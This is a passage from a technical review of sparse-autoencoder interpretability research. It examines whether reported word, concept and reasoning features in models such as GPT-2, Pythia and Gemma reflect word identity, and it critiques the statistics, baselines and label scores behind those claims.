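Every reported share is higher than the ratio of the two averages beside it, by up to 7.7 percentage points, which is too much for rounding to explain. The paper does not explain the averaging. Most likely, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated a share for each word and then averaged the shares, which gives a word with few active features as much weight as one with many. If 6 of one word's 30 active features are sense-blind, and 3 of another word's 6, the average of the two shares is 35%, but pooling the features gives 9 of 36, or 25%. Neither method is wrong, but pooling would put GPT-2's range at 15 to 31%.

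Quadrupling the dictionary size hardly changed the number of sense-blind features per word, except at layer 11, where the number fell by a quarter. Fewer features were active per word in the larger dictionary, so the share of active features that were sense-blind rose slightly at the other four layers. This small effect of size fits the PS-Eval results, in which accuracy stopped improving at about 25,000 features, since both dictionaries here are larger than that.

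The sense-blind share in the smaller dictionary rises from 18% at layer 8 to 29% at layer 11, even though the lexical contribution ratio of the MLP neurons is lowest in GPT-2's last layer. Late layers prepare the prediction of the next token, and a feature that helps with this may depend little on what the current word means.

#### How reliable is the cutoff?

With about ten sentences per meaning, $d$ is as rough an estimate for features as it is for neurons. Some features that don't depend on the meaning will exceed 0.5 by chance, and a feature with a true $d$ of 0.8 will fall below 0.5 about a quarter of the time. These errors partly cancel in a total, but they make the classification of a single feature for a single word unreliable.

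SAE features are also often inactive, which lowers $d$. Suppose a feature is active in six of ten loan sentences and four of ten river sentences, always with the same strength. The means are 0.6 and 0.4 times that strength, the pooled standard deviation is about 0.52 times it, and $d$ is 0.39. The feature counts as sense-blind for "bank" although it is inactive in half of the twenty sentences, whereas a real detector for the written word would be active in all of them.

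The percentages also describe the features active at a typical polysemous word, not all the features in the dictionary. A feature that is sense-blind for 50 words is counted 50 times in the averages, so a few features that are active almost everywhere could account for much of the total.

### Feature 5132

Feature 5132, which Ait Hou and Hwa chose as their example, is of this kind. It is in the smaller dictionary at layer 8, where the average word has 2.7 sense-blind features. Over 407 words, that makes about 1,100 pairs of a word and a sense-blind feature. Feature 5132 is sense-blind for 232 words, so if the same rule applies, it accounts for about a fifth of those pairs.

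The feature is active for at least 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick", "dance", "win" and "cell", so its activation alone doesn't identify which word is present. Ait Hou and Hwa nevertheless conclude that it encodes lexical form.

Activation strength could narrow this down. A feature might activate at 2 on every "foot" and at 9 on every "church" and still have a low $d$ for both words, since $d$ compares only the meanings of one word. Checking this would require comparing how much the activation varies between words with how much it varies between sentences with the same word. Ait Hou and Hwa did something similar when they searched for form detectors among GPT-2's neurons, but they report no such comparison for this feature.

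The number 232 is not evidence of word detection either, because a feature with no connection to any word could easily produce it. Suppose a feature switches on at random for 47.5% of inputs, the rate reported for feature 5132, and always at the same strength. With ten sentences per meaning, it would be active in more than 30% of the sentences for both meanings, and have a $d$ below 0.5, for about 217 of the 407 words (53%). If it has to pass the 30% mark for only one meaning and be active at least once for the other, the number rises to about 280. The reported 232 lies between these two counts.

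#### What very active features respond to

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied what they call dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. These features are puzzling because training is supposed to keep activations sparse.

To test whether training itself creates dense features, Sun and colleagues took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE had dense features again. The residual stream therefore appears to contain signals that are present nearly all the time, and SAEs pick them up.

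They also found that dense features tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens had such a partner, and the overall pattern also appeared in SAEs for GPT-2. Each pair covers a single line, with one feature for each side. If a signal varies around a midpoint, each feature will be active about half the time, which would fit feature 5132's rate of 47.5%.

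Sun and colleagues sorted dense features into several classes:

- Position features follow the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence.
- Some features in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text and seem to mark the current topic, whatever it is.
- Another group, near the end of the model, affects how certain the model is of its next token. Removing one pair of these features lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely they are spread.
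- "Meaningful-word" features, mostly in early layers, are active on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.
- In the last layer, some features make tokens with a particular first letter more likely to come next.

Most of these classes could make a feature sense-blind for hundreds of words. For example, a position feature that is active in the second half of a text will be active at "bank" in some loan sentences and some river sentences, so its averages for the two senses will differ little. A meaningful-word feature would be active at nearly all of Ait Hou and Hwa's test words, which are all nouns and verbs, and like the position feature, it would not distinguish "foot" from "church".

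It is unknown which of these classes, if any, describes feature 5132. The feature is two thirds of the way through GPT-2, so it seems more likely to be a position or topic feature than to belong to the classes found in the first and last layers of Gemma 2 2B. But the classes come mainly from Gemma 2 2B, and Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features they found. They also suspect that some dense features are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Correlating the activation of feature 5132 with position, word class and the entropy of the prediction would be a simple first test.

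The last class in the list is a less obvious lexical confound. One of its features promotes tokens that start with "R" and is active on 16% of all tokens. This feature concerns the spelling of the next word, so the words on which it is active need not share any letters.

#### What "sense-blind" means

A low $d$ does not show why a feature treats two meanings alike. The feature may be responding to a concept that the meanings share. For example, a bank building and a riverbank are both places, so a feature for places could be sense-blind for "bank" and still be labeled correctly. Ait Hou and Hwa reduced this risk by choosing meanings that are far apart in WordNet, but even distant meanings can share a concept.

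They nonetheless describe the 18 to 36% as features that represent one word form rather than a concept, but do not make the comparison with other words needed to show this. The count also leaves out word features that are clearly stronger for one of a word's meanings, so it is not an upper limit.

### A census of single-token features

Cho and colleagues asked whether one vocabulary item dominates a feature's activation, whatever the item means. They searched 3.9 million features in SAEs for six models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs come from three families: res-jb for GPT-2, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, and Llama Scope, which covers two 8-billion-parameter models.

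Neuronpedia lists the 20 tokens that activate each feature most. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations on the list, the gap is

$$\mathrm{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

Purity is the share of the list made up of the most frequent token and its variants, such as capitalised or inflected forms. A single-token feature must have a gap of at least 0.3 and a purity of at least 0.6. Its token must also be a complete word, meaning that it starts with a space.

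One of the features that qualified in GPT-2 is for "Parks". Its gap is 0.38, so the next highest activation is 62% of the highest. Its purity is 0.64, so nearly two thirds of the entries are forms of "park". Its other top tokens include "parking" and "Recreation". "Recreation" is not a form of "park" but often follows "Parks and", so even a feature that meets the definition can respond to a phrase or a topic as well as a word.

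Cho and colleagues found 364 single-token features in GPT-2, and 331 of them (91%) were in layer 0. Layer 1 had 17, and no later layer had more than 4. They report the total as 1.48% of features, but they divided the count for all twelve layers by the 24,576 features in a single layer. The total is 0.12% of the 294,912 features across all layers.

#### Why the count is so low

To meet the gap criterion, a feature needs one activation far above the rest in its list. The criterion therefore excludes the features that respond most steadily to a word. For example, a feature with an activation of 10 at "bank" and 9.5 at "Bank" has a gap of 0.05 and fails, even if nothing else activates it.

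The complete-word rule has an even larger effect. Without it, 4,227 features in GPT-2 would qualify instead of 364. The rule removes features for pieces of words, as intended, but it also removes features for most punctuation, including those for apostrophes, full stops and line breaks, which were among the first single-token features anyone described.

Layer 0 provides a check on how much the criteria miss. The GPT-2 SAEs in the census read the residual stream before each layer, so the layer 0 SAE receives only the token embedding and the position vector, with no context from attention. Each of its features must therefore respond to tokens, positions, or some combination of the two, yet only 331 of the 24,576 (1.35%) count as single-token features. Many of the rest probably respond to groups of tokens, so the census evidently finds only a small and unusual subset of the features that depend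 on word identity.

The result also depends on details of the data. Cho and colleagues repeated the search with a new export of Neuronpedia's lists, limited to ten tokens per feature, and found 164 features instead of 364. Some of the purities they report, such as 0.91 and 0.87, cannot be shares of exactly 20 entries, so list lengths may have varied in the original search too.

#### Comparing families and model sizes

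By these criteria, single-token features are 46 times as common in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B as in the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of that gap comes from the method, because the developers of Llama Scope trained their SAEs with TopK and then converted them to JumpReLU, which changes the activations. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their activation criteria find almost nothing in those SAEs for this reason.

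For their causal experiments they therefore used a second method, which compares each feature's decoder direction with the embeddings of all tokens and doesn't use activations. A feature qualifies if its direction is much closer to one embedding than to any other. They found 3,759 such features for Gemma 2 9B (0.55%) and 2,872 for Llama-3.1-8B (0.27%), which reduces the ratio between the two percentages from 46 to 2. The remaining difference reflects dictionary size, since both models have about 90 such features per layer but the Llama dictionaries are twice as large.

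However, the second method cannot measure how common single-token features are, because it only accepts features in the top 1% of their layer by closeness to a single embedding. Cho and colleagues also applied it to several SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the results were between 0.92% and 1.00%. They conclude that the activation function makes little difference, but the 1% ceiling left little room for the results to differ.

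They also report that single-token features become rarer as models grow, from 1.48% in GPT-2 to 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. The first two figures must be based on different denominators or detection methods, because dividing Gemma 2 2B's total by the width of one layer would give at least the 0.50% they report for layer 0 alone. If 0.47% is a share of the features in all layers, the matching figure for GPT-2 is 0.12%, and the share no longer falls steadily as models grow.

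The decline they report for layer 0, from 1.35% to 0.50% to 0.01%, has similar problems. In GPT-2, that layer's SAE reads the stream before any component has written to it, while the Gemma Scope SAEs read it after the first layer. The 0.50% also comes from the second method, which gives 0.46% for layer 0 of Gemma 2 9B, only 0.04 percentage points lower.

#### Words with conceptual labels

Neuronpedia's automatic description contains the top token itself for 64% of the single-token features in GPT-2 and for 8% of the others. For about a third of the single-token features, then, a reader who relies on the description would not see the exact token that dominates the feature.

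Some of these descriptions may use a related form of the word, but others describe a concept instead. In Gemma 2 2B, a Gemma Scope feature for "operatorname", a LaTeX typesetting command, is labeled "mathematical operators and functions". A feature for the same token in another SAE is labeled "the string operatorname". Cho and colleagues selected both features by direction rather than activation, so the first may also respond to other mathematical text. But if the second label is right for both features, the first is a lexical confound, because its label describes the mathematics that accompanies the command rather than the command itself.

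### Features that a lone token can activate

*Tokenized SAEs* uses a much broader test. It runs GPT-2 on every token in the vocabulary by itself, preceded only by the beginning-of-text marker, and records which features of the layer 8 res-jb SAE become active. Of these features, 76% become active on at least one token, and the other 24% need more context.

The 76% are not all word features. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and a feature passes the test if it responds to just one of them. A true "banking" feature would probably respond to "loan" or "mortgage" without any surrounding text, because these words suggest finance by themselves. Passing shows that a feature doesn't always need context, but the feature may still represent a concept.

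The paper also compared the tokens that activate each feature in isolation with those that activate it in ordinary text. The strongest token matched for 39% of the features that responded to a lone token (about 30% of the whole dictionary), and at least one token matched for 66% (about 50% of the dictionary). For the remaining features in this group, the response to lone tokens is a poor guide to what they do in a sentence.

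Of the first 21 features of this SAE, labelled by hand, 9 are for a single token, such as "in", "told", "example", or "recipe" and its plural. Another 5 are for collections of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years", and 4 involve pairs of tokens. With so few features, the true share of single-token features could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly two thirds.

Cho and colleagues counted one single-token feature among the 24,576 in the same SAE. Both counts can be correct. A feature that is equally active at every "told" is a single-token feature to someone reading its examples, but it fails the gap criterion because its strongest activation does not stand out.

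#### Frequent sequences

*Tokenized SAEs* attributes these features to the statistics of the training text. Some short token sequences occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. The activations for common sequences therefore recur often during training, and an SAE can reduce its average error most by reconstructing those activations well.

Reconstruction error is lower for more frequent single tokens at layers 5, 8 and 11, and fewer features are active for frequent sequences than for rare ones. The relation is weaker for pairs of tokens. The paper estimates that 35 to 45% of features help reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% help reconstruct common pairs. These groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added together.

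Short sequences matter this much partly because they determine most of the activation. In the paper, cutting GPT-2's input to its last three tokens produced vectors that were generally similar to the originals throughout the model. But a minority of features at layer 8 responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. These seemed to be the more meaningful features, though this was an informal judgement.

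The correlation between token frequency and reconstruction error may come from the language model rather than the SAE's training data. The model was trained on more examples of common tokens and may represent them more regularly, which would make them easier for any SAE to reconstruct. One could test this by training SAEs on the same model with text in which rare tokens appear more often than usual. If the error followed the new frequencies, the SAE's training data would be responsible.

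Cho and colleagues found that two thirds of the single-token features in GPT-2's layer 0 are for tokens between the 1,000th and 10,000th most common, and only 6% are for the top 1,000. Very common words may have too many features for most of them to count as single-token. When dozens of features respond to "the" in different contexts, each is strongly active at many tokens of the same kind, and few will have one entry much larger than the others.

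In both papers, features are more token-specific in larger dictionaries. *Tokenized SAEs* finds that each feature responds strongly to fewer different tokens as the dictionary grows, and Cho and colleagues find that the share of single-token features rises from 0.8% to 1.48% when GPT-2's dictionaries become eight times as wide. The sense-blind share, however, barely changed when the dictionary quadrupled. A larger dictionary can replace one feature for "bank" and "lender" with a separate feature for each word without separating the two meanings of "bank".

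### What each percentage measures

These percentages cannot be compared directly because being tied to one token and being sense-blind are separate properties. The denominators also differ, since some percentages are of all the features in a dictionary and others are of only the features active at certain words.

| Source | What counts | Percentage of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ait Hou and Hwa | $d$ below 0.5 between two meanings of a word | Features active at a polysemous word | 18–33% in GPT-2, 19–36% in Pythia-410M |
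| Cho and colleagues, by activation | One complete word stands out in the list of top tokens | All features in all 12 layers of GPT-2 | 0.12% |
| Cho and colleagues, by direction | Direction much closer to one token's embedding than to any other | All features, with a ceiling of 1% per layer | 0.55% in Gemma 2 9B, 0.27% in Llama-3.1-8B |
| *Tokenized SAEs*, lone tokens | At least one token activates the feature without context | All features at layer 8 of GPT-2 | 76% |
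| *Tokenized SAEs*, reconstruction | The feature helps reconstruct common single tokens | All features in medium-sized SAEs such as res-jb | 35–45% |
| *Tokenized SAEs*, by hand | A person reading the examples sees one token | The first 21 features at layer 8 of GPT-2 | 43% |

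## Baselines with random weights and random labels

To show that a feature represents a concept rather than a word, researchers usually rely on an automatic label and a score for how well the label predicts the feature's activity. A null baseline tests this evidence by computing the same score for a system that cannot have learned any meanings. If the score is just as high there, a high score is not evidence of learned meaning. The label may still be right, but showing that requires other evidence.

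### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a version with random numbers in place of all weights, including the embeddings, matching the mean and variance of each original matrix
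- a version with the same kind of random weights but the trained embeddings
- "step 0", the model as it was before training began
- a control with trained weights, in which a new random vector replaces the embedding every time a token occurs

In the control, "bank" has a different vector at every occurrence. In the other four versions, it always starts with the same one.

The TopK SAEs had 32 active features and a dictionary 64 times as wide as the residual stream. For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features and had Llama-3.1-70B write a label for each from the examples that activated it most strongly. The same model then judged new examples using only the label. In the main test, fuzzing, some tokens in a passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In a second test, detection, the judge decides whether a passage contains any token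 that activates the feature. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They also measured how closely each feature is tied to particular tokens. If $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the total activation across the feature's strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

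which is 0 when one token accounts for all the activation and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. The published values appear to be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

In Pythia-6.9B, the label scores of the trained and random versions largely overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The paper shows the average scores only as curves, but it also lists results for two randomly sampled features at each of eight layers. The table gives each version's averages over those 16 features.

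| Version | Label score | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random, including embeddings | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

With so few features, a difference of 0.03 between label scores is not meaningful, but the gap between the control and the rest is far too large to be due to chance.

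In the smallest models, the random versions had relatively low scores, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. The small-model result agrees with Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Reconstruction measures did not separate the versions well either. The SAEs reproduced a broadly similar share of the activations' variance in trained and random models, and often far less in the control. Another common measure, the share of the model's predictive ability that remains when the reconstruction replaces the activations, is useless here because a random model cannot predict text.

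Heap and colleagues found similar patterns with ten times as much SAE training data and with different dictionary sizes. On Pythia-1B, they also tried very small SAEs, with twice as many features as the residual stream has dimensions and four features active at once. Reconstruction was clearly worse, but the label scores hardly changed.

### Why a random transformer has token features

A random transformer knows nothing about banks, but its residual stream still shows where the token "bank" occurs. The token's embedding is still part of the sum at every layer, and random matrices mostly preserve the differences between embeddings. If the entries of an $n \times n$ matrix $W$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance $1/n$, then on average

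$$(xW)\cdot(yW) = x \cdot y$$

A random weight matrix keeps identical vectors identical and orthogonal vectors roughly orthogonal. In the 4,096 dimensions of Pythia-6.9B, the cosine similarity between two random vectors is typically about 0.016 in magnitude, so many tokens can have nearly orthogonal vectors.

Attention with random weights also mixes in earlier tokens, but those tokens vary from text to text, while the contribution of "bank" recurs whenever the word does. That makes "bank" the kind of steady cue a sparsity penalty favours. The SAE for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144 features, about five for every token in the vocabulary. A feature that responds to one token is easy to describe, so its label scores well.

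The control supports this explanation. It has trained weights but no consistent token vectors, and its label scores are at chance. The random versions have consistent token vectors without trained weights, and they score well, so consistent vectors are evidently enough for high scores in the larger models. The control is imperfect because the model was not trained on noise and may process it unusually.

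Heap and colleagues consider two broader explanations, which may both hold. The first is that language itself consists of many elements that each occur rarely, and random networks preserve this structure. The second is that random networks make their inputs look sparser. In their experiments with artificial data, the outputs of a small random MLP looked almost as sparse when the inputs were dense noise as when the inputs were sparse. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

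A baseline that randomizes the layers but keeps the trained embeddings still contains information about word meaning. Trained embeddings place related words such as "loan" and "mortgage" close together, so a finance feature could arise without any trained layers. When the embeddings are random too, "loan" is no closer to "mortgage" than to "violin".

Individual labels show how a high score can mislead. One feature from the version with trained embeddings has a label about "physical body parts or objects held in the hand" and a score of 0.92. All five of its published examples contain "hand", three of them in the phrase "on the other hand". A feature from the version without trained embeddings also scores 0.92, although its label lists "core, literature, meals, and fog", which have no obvious meaning in common.

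### Where trained and random models differ

Entropy does distinguish the models. It rises from layer to layer in the trained Pythia-6.9B but stays low in the random versions, so their features do not become less tied to particular tokens with depth. In the random versions, features that respond to more tokens tend to have worse label scores. The trained model has some features with both high entropy and a high label score, such as one in layer 20 that responds to the beginnings of surnames (entropy 0.64, score 0.90).

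Heap and colleagues treat entropy as only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is. The control's features have high entropy but represent nothing in particular. A feature tied to one token has an entropy of 0 even if it is active for only one of that token's meanings. High entropy together with an accurate label is a better sign of an abstract feature than either alone.

Averaging label scores can make the trained model look worse than the random versions. In layers 16 to 28, the trained model's eight published features average 0.79, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for the random versions. The sample is small, but one feature in layer 28 suggests a reason. Its five examples all concern the company Procter & Gamble, but its label describes "fragments of words" and scores 0.71. A poor label lowers the score even when the feature has a clear subject, and labels for single words are easier to get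 right.

#### A second test on Pythia

Heap and colleagues first titled the paper "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers". They later changed the title to criticize the metrics instead, and they say explicitly that they do not claim SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

An appendix to *SAEBench* supports this narrower claim. It compares SAEs for layer 10 of Pythia-1B with SAEs for the same layer at step 0, before training, and scores their labels by detection instead of fuzzing. The label scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, but single features from its SAEs were much better at predicting known categories, such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review.

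That second measure also needs a baseline. A probe with access to the whole residual stream was 94% accurate on these categories for the trained model and 84% for the random one. The probe receives the average activation over a passage, so in a random model it can use little except which words occur. Those words are therefore often enough to identify a profession or a sentiment, and results from the trained model should be compared with 84%.

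#### Random parts in the SAE itself

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but restricted what the SAE could learn. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values, another fixed the encoder, and a third, "soft-frozen" version kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the summary figures for Gemma 2 2B, the restricted SAEs come close to ordinary ones on label scores (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on predicting known categories from single features (0.69 compared with 0.72).

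These baselines contain more learned information than a random transformer. With a fixed decoder, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active, and a label score depends only on that. Training can also change the soft-frozen directions considerably. If a random unit direction $r$ is at right angles to the embedding of "bank", the direction $0.8\,r$ plus 0.6 times the normalised embedding satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the embedding. That is not far below the average of 0.67 for the single-token features in the census by Cho and colleagues. The results show that good scores don't require precisely learned directions, but they don't show that the features are random.

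The same study trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred much more often than others. The SAEs reproduced 71% of the variance, but three of four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. If language model activations resemble these data, an SAE is more likely to learn an accurate feature for a common word than for a rare concept.

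### When two labels make the same predictions

Random baselines show that a label can score highly even when the feature has no learned meaning, and label scores for trained models have the same weakness. Suppose a feature is active in the first two passages below and inactive in the next two. The columns show what two possible labels predict.

| Passage | "The word 'bank'" | "Finance" |
|---|---|---|
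| The bank refused the loan. | active | active |
| She paid the cheque in at the bank. | active | active |
| The orchestra tuned its violins. | inactive | inactive |
| It will rain this evening. | inactive | inactive |
| He pulled the boat up onto the bank. | active | inactive |
| The lender approved the mortgage. | inactive | active |

Both labels are right on all of the first four passages. The last two passages distinguish between the labels, and both are necessary because there are four possible outcomes. A feature active only in the boat passage responds to the word "bank", and one active only in the lender passage responds to finance. A feature active in neither may respond to "bank" only in its financial sense, which neither label describes. A feature active in both responds to something broader.

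Ordinary test sets contain few passages where the word "bank" appears without the topic of finance, or the topic without the word. Suppose a feature responds to the word, and a test set has 50 passages that activate it and 50 that don't. If 2% of the uses of "bank" mean a riverside, one of the active passages will have that meaning on average. Perhaps one inactive passage will be about finance without mentioning a bank. The label "finance" would then classify 98% of the passages correctly and the label "the word 'bank'" 100%, a difference that a new sample of passages could easily erase.

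Fuzzing can help if a marker falls on "loan" in a passage where only "bank" activates the feature. But most inactive tokens are words like "the", which neither label would include.

Scores also depend on the mix of examples in the test set. In *SAEBench*, the test set for a feature has ten random passages and four in which the feature is active. If the feature is inactive in the random passages, a judge that always answers "inactive" will be right about 71% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores were significantly lower when they tested labels only on random text rather than on a mix of random and strongly activating text, though SAE features still did better than their baselines.

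Random passages can show that a label is far too narrow, as with feature 5132, but they seldom contain a word without its usual subject, or the subject without the word. Someone has to search for such passages or have a language model write them.

### Random labels for parts of speech

Researchers can also leave the model and the SAE unchanged and randomise the categories. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) used this control to test whether SAE features carry information about parts of speech or only about individual words.

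The experiment used Llama-3-8B and the GUM corpus, in which every word has one of 17 tags such as noun, verb or determiner. A linear probe predicted the tag from the SAE's feature activations at layer 30, near the output, with 88% accuracy. In the control, each distinct word had a random tag that it kept wherever it occurred, so "of" might be a verb and "dog" a conjunction. The probe couldn't use grammar to predict these tags and had to memorise the words, which it did with 54% accuracy.

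Bondielli and colleagues conclude that lexical identity plays a minor role, although they also call the confound "not negligible". The confound is large, since 54% is far above the roughly 6% expected from guessing among 17 equally common tags. The 54% may even understate how well the features identify words, because a probe cannot learn the random tag of a word missing from its training data, even if the features identify that word perfectly.

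#### What the gap measures

The 34-point gap shows that the probe does more than memorise an arbitrary list, but not that it uses anything other than word identity. Suppose a representation is a single number, 1 for words that are usually nouns and 0 for words that are usually verbs, whatever the sentence. If every word in the test has its usual role, a probe will get all the real tags right. If half the nouns and half the verbs receive tag A at random and the rest receive tag B, the probe can do no better than 50%. The gap is then 50 points, even though the representation depends only on the word.

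Embeddings have some of this structure because words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. The study also includes a probe on the embeddings alone, and its results match those of the SAE probe:

| Probe | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Embeddings | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Residual stream, layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Macro F1 gives rare tags the same weight as common ones. The paper's text reports 0.97 for the SAE probe, but 0.78 fits better with the gap the paper reports.

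The embedding probe reaches the SAE probe's accuracy using word identity alone, since an embedding contains nothing about the rest of the sentence. The two probes may succeed on different words, and the SAE features may still use context for some of them. The higher accuracy for the residual stream suggests that context adds information, but these figures do not show that word identity plays only a minor role.

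Other results in the study also suggest that the features respond to specific words. Features selected for verbs are often active on nouns with the same form, as in "to drink" and "the drink". For each part-of-speech tag, Bondielli and colleagues counted how many of the most relevant features they needed for 95% of the words with that tag to activate at least one. Nouns needed 34, but coordinating conjunctions, such as "and" and "or", needed only about four. They acknowledge that a few features for specific words would cover such a small class, without a feature for the general concept.

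#### Beyond parts of speech

Words like "drink" offer a better test because the same word can take different tags, so a probe must use context to tag them correctly. A second test leaves all occurrences of certain words out of the training data and checks whether the probe can still tag them. For a concept such as finance, the first test would be to separate the two meanings of "bank", and the second would be to recognise "lender" after training on other financial words. The second test should keep the embedding probe as a baseline, since "lender" may already have an embedding close to those words.

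Reasoning is a property of whole passages rather than words, so it would need a different control, one that assigns a random label to each stock phrase and gives that label to every passage containing the phrase. This would measure how well a probe can memorise phrases like "wait" and "let me". To show that the probe detects reasoning, it would also have to work on reasoning without those phrases.

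Even a successful probe would not justify labeling any single feature. The noun probe gives weight to 10,043 features, many of which could be word features that identify nouns only in combination. To call one of them a "noun" feature, a researcher would have to show that it is active for nouns in general, including unfamiliar ones, and inactive when the same words are used as verbs.

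## Tests that change the text

Researchers can test a feature's label by changing the text in two ways. They can remove the meaning but keep the words, and if the feature stays active, the words are enough to activate it. They can also reword the text without changing its meaning, and if the feature becomes inactive, the meaning alone is not enough.

A feature has to pass both tests to count as a "banking" feature. A feature for the word "bank" fails both. A feature that is active for "bank" only in its financial sense passes only the first test, and a feature that is active on nearly all text passes only the second.

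Ma and colleagues tried both directions on features that appeared to represent reasoning, and no feature passed. They used six language models and 22 settings, each a combination of a model, a layer, a set of reasoning texts and a way of ranking features.

### Choosing the candidates

In each setting, Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of English web pages, books and articles. The reasoning texts came either from s1K-1.1, in which language models work through difficult maths problems, or from General Inquiry, which covers a wider range of questions. The researchers took each feature's highest activation in each text, calculated Cohen's $d$ between the two groups, and kept the 100 features with the largest $d$. Several earlier studies had looked for reasoning features in a similar way. In the 14 main settings, the selected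 features had an average $d$ of 0.68 to 1.04.

All texts were cut to 64 tokens. If the beginning of each text was kept, the comparison is mostly between ordinary prose and the opening lines of a reasoning text, in which a model restates the question and announces a plan. Most deductions come later, so features for phrases like "First, I need to" would then have an advantage.

The two sets of reasoning texts also produced mostly different candidate features. For the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features were shared. A feature for reasoning in general should rank highly with both sets, so most candidates were doubtful before any test.

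### Injecting tokens into ordinary text

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts, and the top two- and three-token sequences. They then inserted some of these into ordinary passages and compared 500 passages with insertions to 500 without.

They had eight ways of doing this. The simplest puts three of the feature's top ten tokens at the beginning, so that "The museum opens at nine" might become "Wait So Let The museum opens at nine". Others scatter the three tokens through the passage, replace existing words with them, or insert a short sequence at a random position. The method with the largest effect determined the feature's class:

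| Class | Largest effect | Share of candidates, 14 main settings |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of at least 0.8 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | $d$ from 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | $d$ below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

Ma and colleagues treat the first three classes as sensitive to injection. By that standard, the share of candidates that were sensitive ranged from 45 to 90% across the 14 main settings, and from 43 to 96% across all 22.

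The cutoff strongly affects these figures. At $d = 0.2$, guessing from the activation alone whether a passage contains inserted tokens would be right only about 54% of the time, assuming normal distributions of equal variance. The next table shows the share of sensitive features with the paper's cutoff and with a cutoff of 0.5, for candidates ranked by $d$. Each range covers both sets of reasoning texts and all layers tested.

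| Model | $d \ge 0.2$ | $d \ge 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layers 17, 22 and 27 | 72–90% | 54–75% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layers 17, 22 and 27 | 45–83% | 29–64% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 59–77% | 39–58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 67–83% | 43–55% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 43–46% | 10–17% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 43–56% | 8–20% |

For Gemma 3 4B, most candidates are sensitive with either cutoff. For the two Gemma 2 models, most of the sensitive features are only weakly sensitive, and "token-driven" is a misleading name for them. The share of sensitive candidates shows no clear trend with depth. Among the three layers of Gemma 3 12B, it is lowest at layer 22, while it hardly differs between the same three layers of Gemma 3 4B on the maths texts.

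#### Is the effect large enough?

Taking the largest of eight effects inflates the counts very little by chance. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of $d$ is only about 0.06, so a feature that didn't respond to the insertions at all would reach 0.2 with at least one of the eight methods less than 1% of the time. The main drawback of this rule is that a feature counts as token-driven even if seven of the eight methods have no effect on it.

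A better test compares the effect of injection with the difference that made the feature a candidate. If reasoning texts differ from ordinary ones by a $d$ of 0.9 and injection produces only 0.25, the tokens explain little of the difference. Ma and colleagues don't report this comparison for individual features, but their averages allow a rough version. In 8 of the 14 main settings, the average effect of injecting a few tokens was larger than the average difference between reasoning and ordinary texts, which is stronger evidence than the percentages. For Gemma 3 4B on maths texts, the average effect was about 1.4 to 1.5, compared with a difference of 0.9.

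The results for layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B on maths texts are less clear. Injection raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning texts. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, a little over a third of the way to the 144 for reasoning texts. The means evidently depend on a few very large activations.

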